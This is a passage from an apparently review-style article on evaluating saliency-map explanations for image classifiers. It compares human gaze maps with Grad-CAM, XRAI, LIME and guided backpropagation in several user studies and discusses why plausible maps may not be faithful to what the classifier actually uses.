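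The same approach failed with a ResNet50 and Grad-CAM. The training was meant to raise the correlation with the human maps, but the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.3 to 68.7 per cent. The study attributes this to the lack of separate attention weights in a convolutional network, which makes it hard to change where the network attends without damaging what it has learned. That may be right, but the result does not show that more human-like attention lowers accuracy, because the network's maps became less like the human ones.

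Gaze data can also be useful in training for reasons unrelated to explanation. *Learning from human attention for attribute-assisted visual recognition* reports that training a model with gaze data from a bird-classification game helped it tell similar species apart and recognise classes missing from the training pictures.

### Recognising a scene from a twentieth of the picture

In their follow-up, Müller and colleagues tested how useful the marked parts of a picture are to people and to the network. They blacked out all but the most important 5 per cent of each of the 60 scenes from their earlier study. They selected that 5 per cent using deliberate gaze, mouse drawings, Grad-CAM or XRAI (the gradient-based method that scores whole regions).

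In the first experiment, 24 people saw a word such as "desert" for one second and then one of these masked pictures, and had to decide whether the two matched. The wrong words came from any of the other five categories, so people could often reject them by colour alone, for example when "office" was followed by a patch of sand. The second experiment, with 24 new people, was harder because the wrong word always came from the most similar category, such as "wheat field" for a desert. The table gives the error rates from the second experiment, where guessing would produce 50 per cent errors. It also shows how often ResNet-152's top five answers included the correct one for the same masked pictures of objects.

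| Visible part chosen by | Objects, people's errors | Indoor scenes, people's errors | Landscapes, people's errors | Objects, network correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% |

On average, people did better with the parts that other people had chosen, which favours gaze as a guide to what readers find useful. But Grad-CAM's maps were not more useful where they matched gaze more closely. In the earlier study, Grad-CAM overlapped with deliberate gaze most on objects and least on landscapes. On objects, however, people made far more errors with Grad-CAM than with gaze (15.0 per cent compared with 4.0), while the differences on indoor scenes and landscapes were not significant.

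Whether a map that resembles human gaze is also useful depends on where the evidence in the image is. Grad-CAM often marked the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and left the more distinctive top hidden. Such a map overlaps with gaze but leaves out the part people need. In a desert, one patch of sand is nearly as informative as another, so a map can miss the places people looked at and still be useful.

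Overlap with human maps is also a poor guide to which method is more useful. Morrison, Mehra and Perer compared Grad-CAM and XRAI with human attention masks for 100 ImageNet photographs in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*. With a ResNet-101, Grad-CAM was slightly closer to the human masks, with an intersection over union of 0.216 compared with 0.197 for XRAI. With EfficientNet, another convolutional network, XRAI was closer, at 0.221 compared with 0.189. People made twice as many errors with Grad-CAM as with XRAI on Müller and colleagues' objects, which could not be predicted from these small differences, although the two studies used different pictures and networks.

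#### The network and the same masked pictures

Müller and colleagues conclude that people's and the network's results with the two heat-map methods largely agreed. Both recognised objects better with XRAI and landscapes better with Grad-CAM. But the network's differences are based on few pictures. Out of 20 pictures of each kind, it recognised ten objects with XRAI and six with Grad-CAM, and three landscapes with Grad-CAM and none with XRAI. It recognised no indoor scenes from 5 per cent of the picture.

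People did about equally well with human maps made from gaze and from drawings, while the network recognised 16 of the 20 objects from drawings and only seven from gaze. The two kinds of map show much of the same content, but gaze leaves many separate blobs and a drawing usually leaves one connected area. Müller and colleagues suspect that the blobs and their sharp edges made the objects harder for the network to recognise.

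When Liu and colleagues tested the faithfulness of gaze maps by inserting pixels in the order of each map, the visible area may have consisted of scattered patches on a black background. The gaze maps may therefore have scored badly partly because of their shape, and not only because people and classifiers use different features. Smoothing the gaze maps and heat maps until their bright areas were equally connected would help to separate these causes.

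The results also depended on how much of the picture was visible. As Müller and colleagues uncovered more of the indoor scenes, the network did best with XRAI, reaching 90 per cent when over 30 per cent of the picture was visible. XRAI was the worst method for people on those scenes when only 5 per cent was visible. On objects, the network did worse with drawings and XRAI as more of the picture was uncovered, which suggests that masking itself affects its answers.

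In the third experiment, 32 people from the first two experiments rated how well each visible part showed its category, from 1 to 10. On objects, drawings averaged 9.7, gaze 9.4, XRAI 8.6 and Grad-CAM 6.7. On indoor scenes, Grad-CAM averaged 7.2 and XRAI 4.5. The ratings closely matched the error rates, so people were good at judging which parts helped them to recognise a scene.

They were not judging whether the classifier had used those parts. The copyright tag from the horse pictures would do badly in all three experiments because nobody could recognise a horse from it, but the classifier's reliance on the tag is the most important thing a user of that classifier could learn.

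### Estimating a classifier's accuracy

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether people understand the classifier. Its experiment had 166 participants, mostly graduates in information or communication technology. Each participant saw maps for a ResNet50 classifier from only one method: Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs from one ImageNet class with their heat maps. They estimated what percentage of pictures from that class the network classified correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs, shown without maps, the network would get right. Afterwards they answered questions about how much they trusted the maps and the classifier, and how satisfied they were with the explanations.

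| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of accuracy estimates, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Insertion | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
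| Share of the map inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Participants with Grad-CAM maps estimated accuracy significantly better than the other two groups. On single photographs, they did significantly better than only the LIME group. The differences are small, and none of the three groups did much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. There was no group without maps, so the experiment can't show that Grad-CAM helped, only that it did better than the alternatives.

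Even that advantage may come partly from the display. Kares and colleagues laid the Grad-CAM maps over the photograph, but they showed the LIME maps with the photograph only faintly visible behind them and the guided backpropagation maps without it. Participants could see the original photograph above each map, but those in the Grad-CAM group didn't have to match the two in their heads.

Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, although Grad-CAM led to better estimates. Someone choosing a method by users' trust ratings would therefore have had no reason to prefer Grad-CAM.

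#### User results and mathematical measures

Guided backpropagation had the best values on four of the seven mathematical measures in this experiment, including deletion, but it did not lead to the best estimates. Kares and colleagues suggest that it may suit audits and other uses where faithfulness matters most, though they note that the evidence is inconclusive. This suggestion is hard to accept because Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produces almost the same maps after the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Its maps mostly mark edges, and deleting thin edges all over an object may make the object unrecognizable to any network. The maps could therefore score well on deletion whether or not they reflect what this network has learned.

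Kares and colleagues also tested whether participants' estimates were better for classes whose maps had better mathematical scores. The results were mixed:

- A larger share of the map inside the object's box went with better estimates for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. For Grad-CAM, an increase of 0.1 in this share went with an error about 1.4 points smaller.
- Better deletion scores went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, but better insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME.
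- Maps that changed more when the researchers slightly altered the picture went with better estimates for Grad-CAM and LIME, although such instability is supposed to be a fault.

These links are weaker evidence than their statistical significance suggests. The mathematical scores varied only between the 12 classes, and the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not for other differences between classes. A link could therefore appear just because a few classes were easy to judge for some other reason. Kares and colleagues mention an earlier study that found no link between the share of the map inside the box and how well people predicted a classifier's output.

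The result for the object's box is still this experiment's closest evidence on the question about gaze, since outlines of objects match gaze fairly well. The result may have arisen because people assume a classifier is good when its maps lie on the object. ResNet50 gets most ImageNet photographs right, so this assumption would often lead to a good estimate.

The task would fail for the classifier that relied on the copyright tag. Maps that marked the tag would lead people to expect poor accuracy, but the classifier scored high on horse pictures from the same collection. Maps that wrongly marked the horse would lead to a better estimate. Unfaithful maps would therefore do better on this task even though faithful ones reveal the fault, because the task measures accuracy on the usual pictures and not on pictures without the tag.

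### Trust without understanding

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested whether people can tell from heat maps what a network relied on. The pictures had written captions, and the networks depended much more on the picture than on the caption. Fifty crowd workers saw maps from two gradient-based methods, neither Grad-CAM, and judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more to the network. They answered correctly only 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. For one network, they thought the caption was more important.

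Participants were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence did not indicate whether they had understood the network. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) warns that users tend to trust explanations too much, even wrong ones, and recommends objective tests of understanding instead of ratings.

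Readers can compare a heat map with the picture and with their own idea of what a horse looks like, but not with the inside of the classifier. Their trust can therefore rise with a map's plausibility even when its faithfulness falls. Liu and colleagues' adjusted maps for image classifiers, for example, gained trust while losing faithfulness. Ratings worked well in Müller and colleagues' third experiment because people could see everything they needed for the judgement.

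Heat maps in general have not compared well with other kinds of help. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports a study that separately varied whether people saw heat maps and whether they saw the classifier's scores. Kares and colleagues cite it as evidence that heat maps may do little to help people predict a classifier's answers. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies, finds that other kinds of explanation usually did better than heat maps. In one of those studies, seeing the classifier's confidence scores helped people adjust how far they agreed with it, but seeing heat maps did not. In another, heat maps alone did not improve medical diagnoses, but combining them with the classifier's predictions and scores did.

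The review also describes an experiment with maps made without the classifier. People who saw these maps were worse at predicting the classifier's answers than people who saw no explanation, while people who saw real heat maps did better than those who saw the substitutes. Gaze maps are also made without the classifier, so a heat-map method that imitated gaze perfectly would give the same map for a photo of a horse whether the classifier used the animal or the copyright tag.
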